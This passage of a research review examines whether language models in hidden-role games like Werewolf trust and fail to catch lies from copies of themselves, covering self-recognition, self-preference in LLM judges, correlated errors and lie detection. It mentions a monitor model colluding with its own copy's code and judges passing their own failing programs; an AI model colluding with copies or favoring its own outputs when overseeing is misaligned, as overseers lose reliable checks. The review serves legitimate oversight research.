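Labels also affect whom a model believes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a question and the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. They switched 6.9% of the time when the participants were labeled as GPT models, and 16.4% when they were labeled as members of the model's own family, though the increase over no labels was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the answers, so similar writing can't explain the difference.

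Any shared group label may have the same effect as a family name. Soffer and colleagues got as large a rise by putting the model and the other participants in "Group Blue", and a larger fall by putting the others in "Group Green". When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the family labels, the agents split along the false labels, and colors worked as well as family names. Soffer and colleagues removed most of the effect by asking the models to reason before answering. Models playing villagers in Werewolf usually reason before they vote, so a label might influence them less.

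The safest way to test the effect of shared weights is to use a prompt that doesn't identify the models playing. A researcher could test the effect of labels separately by telling some villagers truthfully, and others falsely, that a speaker is a copy of them.

### Different lies for different listeners

Hiding the labels solves only part of the problem, because a liar can also adapt to what the other players write. If Gemini proposes banks to other models and rotations to its copies, villagers in a same-model game judge different lies from those in a cross-model game.

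Suppose every villager catches 80% of crude lies and 50% of subtle ones, whoever tells them. Of a werewolf's lies, 60% are crude when it lies to strangers but only 20% when it lies to copies of itself, perhaps because the copies question crude lies more quickly. Strangers would then catch 68% of its lies and copies 56%. The 12-point gap would look like a shared blind spot, although copies and strangers are equally good at catching each kind of lie. Subtracting the players' skills would not remove the gap, because the formula gives each model a single lying skill, whoever it lies to.

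At a mixed table, a werewolf's public message reaches villagers running its own model and villagers running other models at the same time. Researchers could record each villager's private suspicion before and after the message, as Mirakhor did, and adjust for each model's skill at detection. Any remaining difference between the two groups can't come from the werewolf telling them different lies.

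Replaying recorded games would also measure how the werewolf adjusts its lies for copies of itself. Researchers could collect lies a model told to its copies and lies it told to other models, then show both sets to copies and to other models. If the copies miss more lies in both sets than their general skill predicts, the cause is how they read the model's lies. If every judge misses more of the lies told to copies, the cause is how the model lies to its copies.

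## Can a model recognize its own writing, and does it then trust it?

If Alice favors Bob because they are copies, she may be recognizing his writing as her own model's and trusting him more for that reason. She would have to recognize it from a few sentences by a player with a role to hide. Most of the evidence comes from longer texts written outside games.

### Picking out one's own text

The standard tests come from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. In a paired test, a model saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person and had to pick its own, so guessing would be right half the time. In a single-text test, the model saw one summary and answered yes or no when asked if it had written it.

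Without any training for the task, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize its own writing, and it very rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it was.

A model can do well on the paired test without recognizing its own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* contrasts the GPT-4 result with *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), in which models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it. A model that does this will seem to recognize its own writing when compared with a weaker model but fail when compared with a stronger one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did struggle to distinguish their summaries from those of stronger models.

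Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a cruder version of this habit with short Python programs. Most of the models they tested tended to claim the longer program. These are six of their 14 pairings:

| Judge and rival | Judge's program was longer | Judge picked its own program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81% |
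| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 53% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 | 6% | 31% |

The two percentages correlated at 0.93 across all 14 pairings. Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type hints, renamed the variables and repeated some of the tests. Ten of the 12 new results were between 44% and 58%, none distinguishable from chance. A trained classifier could tell most pairs apart, so the programs still contained clues to their authors that the models didn't use.

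For single programs, Barkhordar and Thapa report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of its own programs that a model says it wrote and the share of other programs that it says it didn't write. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Five models scored between 49% and 58% on three sets of problems.

Most models also failed to recognize their own ordinary prose in 2025. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Know Thyself?*, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written each of 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones.

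Those averages don't rule out some ability to tell the texts apart. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others would have some ability, yet it would be right only 69% of the time. A harder test, in which the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, gives stronger evidence of failure. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts.

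The newest models do far better, at least at naming the company whose model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 59%. The successful models cited habits such as Claude's spaced dashes and dry wit, Gemini's stock clichés and GPT's hedged claims.

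But these models were bad at naming the exact model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named it for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for none from the 24 models released in 2026. A new model has probably been trained on a lot of its predecessors' writing, but little or none of its own. It may therefore recognize the style its company's models share without being able to tell a copy of itself from another of those models. If models favor other players because they recognize their style, they should also favor other models from the same company, as they did in Murphy's final votes.

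A model's favoritism toward its own family might extend to models from other companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues point to Anthropic's reports that the developers of both models had trained on Claude's outputs. A villager played by Claude might then mistake a werewolf played by Kimi K3 for another Claude model. Researchers testing for this favoritism would do better to choose models whose writing the judge doesn't confuse with its own.

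### Does recognizing a text raise its rating?

Self-preference means rating one's own text above equally good text by others. Panickssery and colleagues measured it by showing models the same pairs of summaries and asking which was better. If two models agreed about quality, the shares of the time each chose its own summary over the other's would add up to 100%. If GPT-4 chose its own summary 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 chose its own 60% of the time, the total would be 130%, so at least one of them would be favoring its own work. The total was above 100% for every pair of models the researchers tested.

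To test whether recognizing its own writing causes a model to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to pick out their own. Both models reached over 90% accuracy. The better a trained model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them, even for articles from a news source it had not trained on. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting their vowels, followed the same trend.

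This is the best evidence that recognition leads to preference, but there is another explanation. Both questions asked the model to choose between the same two summaries, so training it to choose its own when asked which one it wrote may also have taught it to choose its own when asked which is better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

Telling a judge who wrote each text is a more direct test. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the authors' names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary wrongly labeled as its own on one of the two sets of articles. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

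*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a small effect in the opposite direction with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, but revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. If recognition caused the bias, telling judges which answer was theirs should have increased it. But the judges may have already recognized their answers without the names, or corrected for the bias once they saw the names.

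#### When the judge's own answer is worse

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so later studies look at cases where its answer is known to be worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this method still exaggerates the bias, because a model also has trouble judging answers to questions it got wrong. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge still chose the substitute over a better answer.

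On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better choice, only 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons on various tasks, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were instead 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

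The 10.4% figure makes the bias sound smaller than it is. An unbiased judge that guessed on every hard question would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the older measure counts all those choices as self-preference. A 19-point gap between a judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes is still large.

The gap can be larger when the judge has to check a fact. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges decided whether programs passed specific tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed it 38% of the time if GPT-5 had written it, and 1.9% of the time if an unrelated model had. Better programmers make subtler mistakes, which explains some of this difference. But on tests that both programs failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3 235B.

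Nine open models in the same study also reported whether they recognized their own programs. When they did, they were 1.9 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as those of unrelated models, but only 0.7 times as likely when they didn't. This fits the idea that recognition raises trust, but the same pattern would appear if a model claimed any program that looked good, because a model that overlooked a bug would then both claim the program and pass it.

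#### Familiarity without recognition

A model could also favor its own text without knowing who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that models rate predictable (low-perplexity) text highly whoever wrote it, and that perplexity influenced every model's choices more than it influenced people's.

Perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and perplexity, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judges also favored English answers over equally predictable Chinese ones. Players in a game normally share a language, so perplexity could matter more or less in games.

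Surface style may also matter. Barkhordar and Thapa found only one clear case of self-preference in code, by Claude Haiku 4.5, and it disappeared after they removed the comments and renamed the variables. These changes didn't affect what the programs did, which suggests that Haiku preferred its own style.

### What is left in a short message

How much recognition could matter in a game depends on how accurate it is. Suppose Alice's trust in a speaker rises by b in log-odds whenever she takes the message for her own model's. If her balanced accuracy is a, the share of copies' messages she claims is higher than the share of strangers' messages she claims by 2a − 1. On average, she therefore favors her copies by

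(2a − 1) × b

With b = 0.3, a model with 58% balanced accuracy, the best result for single programs, would favor its copies by only 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.05, about the size of the effect Żatuchin measured. A model with 98% accuracy would favor them by 0.29, nearly the full 0.3.

Messages in games are much shorter than the texts on which models reached 98%. Mini-Mafia, for example, truncates them to 200 characters, or about 35 words. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could identify human authors, and length seemed to matter. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of full peer reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries, even though just two people had written the summaries.

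Short texts can still show signs of who wrote them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations clearly separate its own summaries from those written by people, even when the summaries are very short. But the study needed a separate classifier to read the activations, and a model's writing is probably harder to distinguish from another model's than from a person's. Messages also add up over a game. Ten messages of 200 characters come to about 350 words, more than the shorter texts that Bai and colleagues used.

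*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can recognize text written under a role. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyzed political statements under the same instructions. Claude then had to identify which of the four wrote each analysis. It was right 70% of the time, against 25% by chance, and identified 97% of Gemini's texts and 79% of its own. Dietrich suggests that Claude may be recognizing itself, but it seems able to recognize several models' styles, and it recognized Gemini's more reliably than its own.

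After seeing ten labeled analyses by each model, Claude identified the author correctly 99.6% of the time. In a game, Alice can compare Bob's writing with her own earlier messages in the conversation, even if she didn't learn from training how her model writes. Llama-3.3-70B got only 39% right with the same number of examples, so weaker models may not benefit much from this comparison.

But these analyses contained no lies or replies to other speakers. In a game, players answer each other and repeat each other's phrases, which could blur the differences between models. Cui and colleagues found that playing a werewolf also changes a model's language.

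Alice also has to notice the resemblance without being asked about it. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment by Gardner-Challis and colleagues in which models monitored code written by their own copies. A monitor trained to recognize this code could collude effectively with the copy that wrote it, but self-recognition was weak without prompting or training.

Some of the ways a model can identify its own output would not help Alice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models may check a text against what they had intended to write, but Alice never intended to write Bob's message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) studies how models tell their own messages in a chat from those of the user or the system, but Bob's messages reach Alice as input, as every other player's do.

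No published study appears to have tested whether models recognize copies of themselves in hidden-role games. Researchers could test this with little extra effort by privately asking each player, at the end of mixed games, which of the others were copies of it. They should calculate balanced accuracy separately for copies that lied and copies that didn't, since a copy playing a werewolf may be harder to recognize. They could also check whether each player had trusted the ones it named, ideally using suspicions recorded before anyone asked about copies.

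*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes a text version of the mirror test for animals, in which an agent has to decide whether its conversation partner is itself, someone else or a mimic. A researcher could adapt this test to Werewolf by having a different model imitate Alice's style. If Alice trusted the mimic as much as a real copy, her preference for copies would depend on style rather than shared weights.

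### Preferring a message and believing it

Nearly all the work on self-preference measures only judgments of quality, which can differ from trust. For example, Alice might think Bob's speech was the best of the day and still vote to exile him.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) measured belief by whether a model changed its answer after seeing someone else's. It tested four models on reading, reasoning and moral questions. The models followed answers attributed to human experts more often than answers attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong. Like Soffer and colleagues' experiment with family labels, this one varied the stated source of the answers, so it can't show whether familiar writing makes a claim more believable.

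*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how the beliefs of 40 open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, change as they read Werewolf dialogue. The dialogue comes from games that language models played against themselves. If several of the 40 models also wrote the dialogue, an analyst could correct for skill and compare how much each accusation changed the beliefs of copies of the model that wrote it with how much it changed those of other models.

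Until someone makes that comparison, GPT-5's mistakes about its own programs are the closest evidence. When GPT-5 had to decide whether something was true, it was wrong far more often if it had written the program. But the programs weren't written to deceive anyone, and GPT-5 could have made these mistakes because it had the same blind spot when writing and judging, even if it didn't recognize or favor its own work.

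## Do models of one family miss the same lies?

If GPT-5 overlooked its own bugs because of a blind spot, other companies' models may share some of its blind spots. A lie that fools Alice, who runs the same model as Bob, would then often fool villagers running other models too, so the same-model effect would be small even though the blind spot was real.

### How mistakes overlap

Two models have correlated errors if they are wrong about the same items more often than their accuracies would imply if their errors were independent. If two judges each decide correctly 70% of the time whether a statement is a lie, and their mistakes are independent, both misjudge 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of statements. The second judge correctly judges 70% of the statements that the first gets wrong, and when the two agree, they are right 84% of the time.

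Suppose both judges are wrong about 20% of statements. The second judge then corrects only a third of the first one's mistakes. When they agree, they are right 75% of the time, so asking the second judge adds little.

Error consistency is a common measure of this overlap. It starts from the share of items on which two judges are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected from independent judges:

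k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Independent judges with 70% accuracy would both be right on 49% of statements and both wrong on 9%, for an expected share of 58%. The correlated judges are both right on 60% and both wrong on 20%, so k = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. k is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who make exactly the same mistakes.

Multiple-choice questions complicate this because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced a version of the formula, called CAPA, that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. The complication doesn't arise when a judge only has to decide whether a player is lying, because there is only one wrong answer.

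A same-model effect requires a link between the judges' mistakes and the lies that the werewolf chooses, so overlap between judges is not enough to show one. If every villager is a copy of one model and they all miss the same lies, extra villagers add few independent opinions, whichever model plays the werewolf. This weakness makes the village worse at detecting every werewolf, so subtracting the skills cancels it out.

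### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Picking wrong answers at random would give 13% and 33%. Even very different models would agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone.

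On Hugging Face, when two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models did. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

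An analysis of 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that mistakes overlap more as models improve. It compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so training shared within a company can't explain the trend. Mistakes overlapped only slightly more on harder questions. Faulty answer keys might explain part of the trend, because two strong models that both give the right answer would then be marked as making the same mistake.

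These comparisons use a single set of answers from each model, so they can't show how often a model repeats its own mistakes. Sampling several answers to each question solves this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled five answers to every question from each model, giving up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counted how often both were wrong in the same way, then adjusted for chance. Pairing a model's answers with each other would give the same measure for two copies of one model.

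*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares copies of the same model. Fifteen small models each made rough estimates of quantities several times. Copies of a model shared its average error on each question in a given run, but their remaining errors were practically unrelated. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions had little effect on the models' shared error.

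Two other studies compared close relatives instead of copies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that work with both images and text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges, including two trained from the same Qwen model by the same procedure, with different random seeds. The errors correlated as follows:

| Task | Related models | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 (different models) |
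| Questions for image-and-text models | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 (different families) |
| Judging | 0.36 to 0.39 (same base model and procedure) | 0.24 (different models, on average) |

Related models overlap more in each row, but other pairs overlap a good deal too. Together, the 17 models in *Hidden Clones* provided less independent information than three models with unrelated errors would.

Choosing a model from another family doesn't reliably help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the difference between families varied from one dataset to the next. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the mistakes of a Gemma judge and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge were more alike than those of any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes. The paper had predicted that the Gemma and Qwen judges would make different mistakes. Pairing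 a reluctant judge with a decisive one worked better, although the experiment had only six setups.

The same could be true in Werewolf. A trusting villager misses lies, while a suspicious one accuses honest players, so they misjudge different statements. Two copies of one model, one instructed to accuse more readily than the other, might therefore complement each other better than two equally trusting models from different companies.

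Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1%. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model per developer. Some lies might similarly fool every model in a game.

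Voting can't correct a mistake that most voters make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but weaker models could outvote it, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Models' errors can correlate highly even if the models don't think alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 events. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Any two forecasters' errors on an event therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who drew their probabilities at random between 0 and 1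 would have errors that correlate at 0.75.

### Judging werewolves from single messages

Cui and colleagues gave five models 480 messages from their Chinese Werewolf games and asked whether each message came from a werewolf or a villager. The 12 models that had played the games each contributed 20 messages as a werewolf and 20 as a villager. GLM-5.3-Flash was right 70.2% of the time, Qwen3-235B 68.8%, Kimi K2.6 66.7%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 60.8%.

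Each judge had at least one related model among the players, who included GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and two Qwen models. No judge read messages from copies of itself. The published accuracies combine all 12 speakers, and Cui and colleagues note that one judge per family is too few to identify family effects. Separating the results by judge and speaker would leave 40 messages for each pair, enough to detect an average effect of shared family or provider of about 10 percentage points after correcting for skill.

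The setup could hide a smaller effect of model family. Each judge saw the name of the speaker's model and, for the accuracies above, two labeled messages per role from that model's other games. These examples show how the model talks as a werewolf, which a judge from the same family might otherwise have been better at guessing. GPT-OSS recognized 15% of the werewolf messages without examples and 41% with them.

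Cui and colleagues also caution that the judges were recognizing roles, which is different from catching lies, since a werewolf can state facts and a villager can be mistaken. Simple text classifiers distinguished the werewolf side from villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but distinguished villagers from the seer and other special roles on the good side slightly better, at 89.8%. Judges may therefore be picking up largely on how players in each role talk, whether or not they are lying.

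Another of their tests hints that the signs of a werewolf differ between models. Classifiers trained on one model's messages were right about other models' messages only 52.7% of the time, close to chance. They were right 95.9% of the time on the model they were trained on, but this was measured on the training messages, which they could have partly memorized. Testing them on games held out from training would make the comparison fair. If they still did much better on their own model, there would be signs specific to that model that another copy of it could recognize.

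### Asking the speaker whether it lied

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) labels individual statements instead of roles. In 100 games of eight-player Werewolf, each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive, and every other player privately judged it. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labeled it deceptive 71% to 73% of the time.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because speakers labeled 69% of all statements deceptive, and a player who called everything deceptive would have done almost as well. The label also covered leaving out information, so villagers applied it to about 71% of their own statements, close to the werewolves' 76%. The label therefore does little to identify who was lying to help the werewolves.

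The published counts are also inconsistent. The workshop abstract by Agarwal and colleagues gives 7,230 statements, while one table in the full paper covers 324 and another covers 710. None matches 100 games averaging the reported 32.4 statements. The paper doesn't name the model or models that played, so readers can't tell whether the players were judging copies of themselves. The method would still be useful in games with known models, because it records what the speaker intended and what every listener believed about the same statement.

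### Models judging their own recorded lies

Outside games, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models can recognize their own lies. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The study used Claude models in five situations where they often lied, in some cases because the researchers had trained them to. When asked to classify their own statements, the models achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement, so guessing gives 0.5.

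In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that open models told under various kinds of pressure, then asked the models about them. The models did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied. Alice answers the first, easier question when she judges Bob.

The ability to recognize lies varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99, Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were near chance. A strong model can therefore recognize many lies generated by its own weights. But the transcripts often include the request or threat that led to the lie, whereas Alice can't see Bob's instructions.

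Testing a model only on its own lies doesn't show whether another model would catch more of them. Hopkins and colleagues published datasets that could help answer this, with about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. A researcher could use them to have every model judge every other model's lies. However, GPT-5 made the final decision about what counted as a lie, and its review changed about a quarter of the labels. Judges that make the same mistakes as GPT-5 would therefore look more accurate than they are.

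In *Lies We Can See*, Qwen3.6-27B labeled the kinds of deception in records of Among Us games, including games that its own copies had played. Its labels agreed with people's at 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at 0.79. If Qwen's labels matched people's less well on Qwen's games than on GPT-4.1-mini's, Qwen could be worse at detecting deception by its own copies, or their games could be harder for anyone to label. Having both models label both sets of games would help show which explanation is right. The task also differs from Alice's, because the labeling model had the imposters' identities.

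Judges from different companies can agree closely about deception. In *Confidently Deceptive*, three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labeled 600 responses, and the two strongest judges agreed at 0.80 on the same scale. Nobody had established which responses were deceptive, so the agreement could reflect shared accuracy, shared mistakes or both.

### What recordings make easier to test

In a live game, Alice's questions change what Bob says next, and her teammates' votes affect whether she hears from him again. With a recording, every judge reads the same conversation, so a difference between two judges can't come from Bob telling them different lies or from one of them being more persuasive.

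Overlapping mistakes reduce the number of lies needed to measure the same-model effect. Suppose models A and B each supply n recorded lies, both judge all of them, and each misses about half. We can estimate the effect with the earlier formula, using missed lies instead of wins. If both judges find the same lies hard, so that their mistakes correlate at r, the variance of the estimate falls from 0.25/n to 0.25(1 − r)/n. With r = 0.5, detecting a 5-point effect takes 392 lies from each model instead of 784. The researcher should take the lies from different games and mix them with true claims.

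A judge reading a recording also can't question the speaker, and it has no earlier messages of its own to compare with the liar's. The liar chose its words for the original players, who may have been copies of it or different models. Some lies might also become convincing to a copy only through a long exchange, as the essays in Pan and colleagues' experiment seemed to, so a judge that reads only Bob's last message might miss what fooled Alice.

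### From exam mistakes to lies

None of these studies measures whether two models of one family miss the same lies more often than two unrelated models do. Results from the other tasks suggest that they would, though perhaps not by much. This inference is weak because mistakes on exams differ from mistakes about who is lying.

Two models that give the same wrong answer on an exam may have learned the same falsehood from similar text. A model that has learned a falsehood will also accept it when judging other models' answers, and related models are more likely to repeat it. In an experiment from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51%, against 41% for the small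 Qwen model).

Bob knows that he is a werewolf, so he doesn't believe his own lie. His role was dealt when the game began, so Alice can't have learned a wrong answer about it in training. A shared false belief, such as a mistaken idea of how a real seer behaves, would matter only if Bob's story relied on it.

A shared sense of what sounds convincing is more likely to carry over. In the earlier example, Bob chose from ten equally good lies and overrated his choice by about 1.5 standard deviations. If errors in rating lies correlated as strongly as errors in making rough estimates, a copy would overrate his choice by about 1.4 standard deviations and a different model by about 0.9. The different model would make roughly two thirds of the copy's error, so only the remaining third would appear as a same-model effect. This only illustrates how a large error can produce a modest effect, since the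 correlations between models' ratings of lies could be quite different.

If stronger models also converge in what they find convincing, the gap between same-model and cross-model games should shrink further, because Claude would miss more of GPT's lies and GPT more of Claude's. Once the gap closed, a grid of win rates would show no same-model effect, even if every model missed the same lies. To find these shared failures, researchers would have to give the recorded messages to judges that make different mistakes, such as people.
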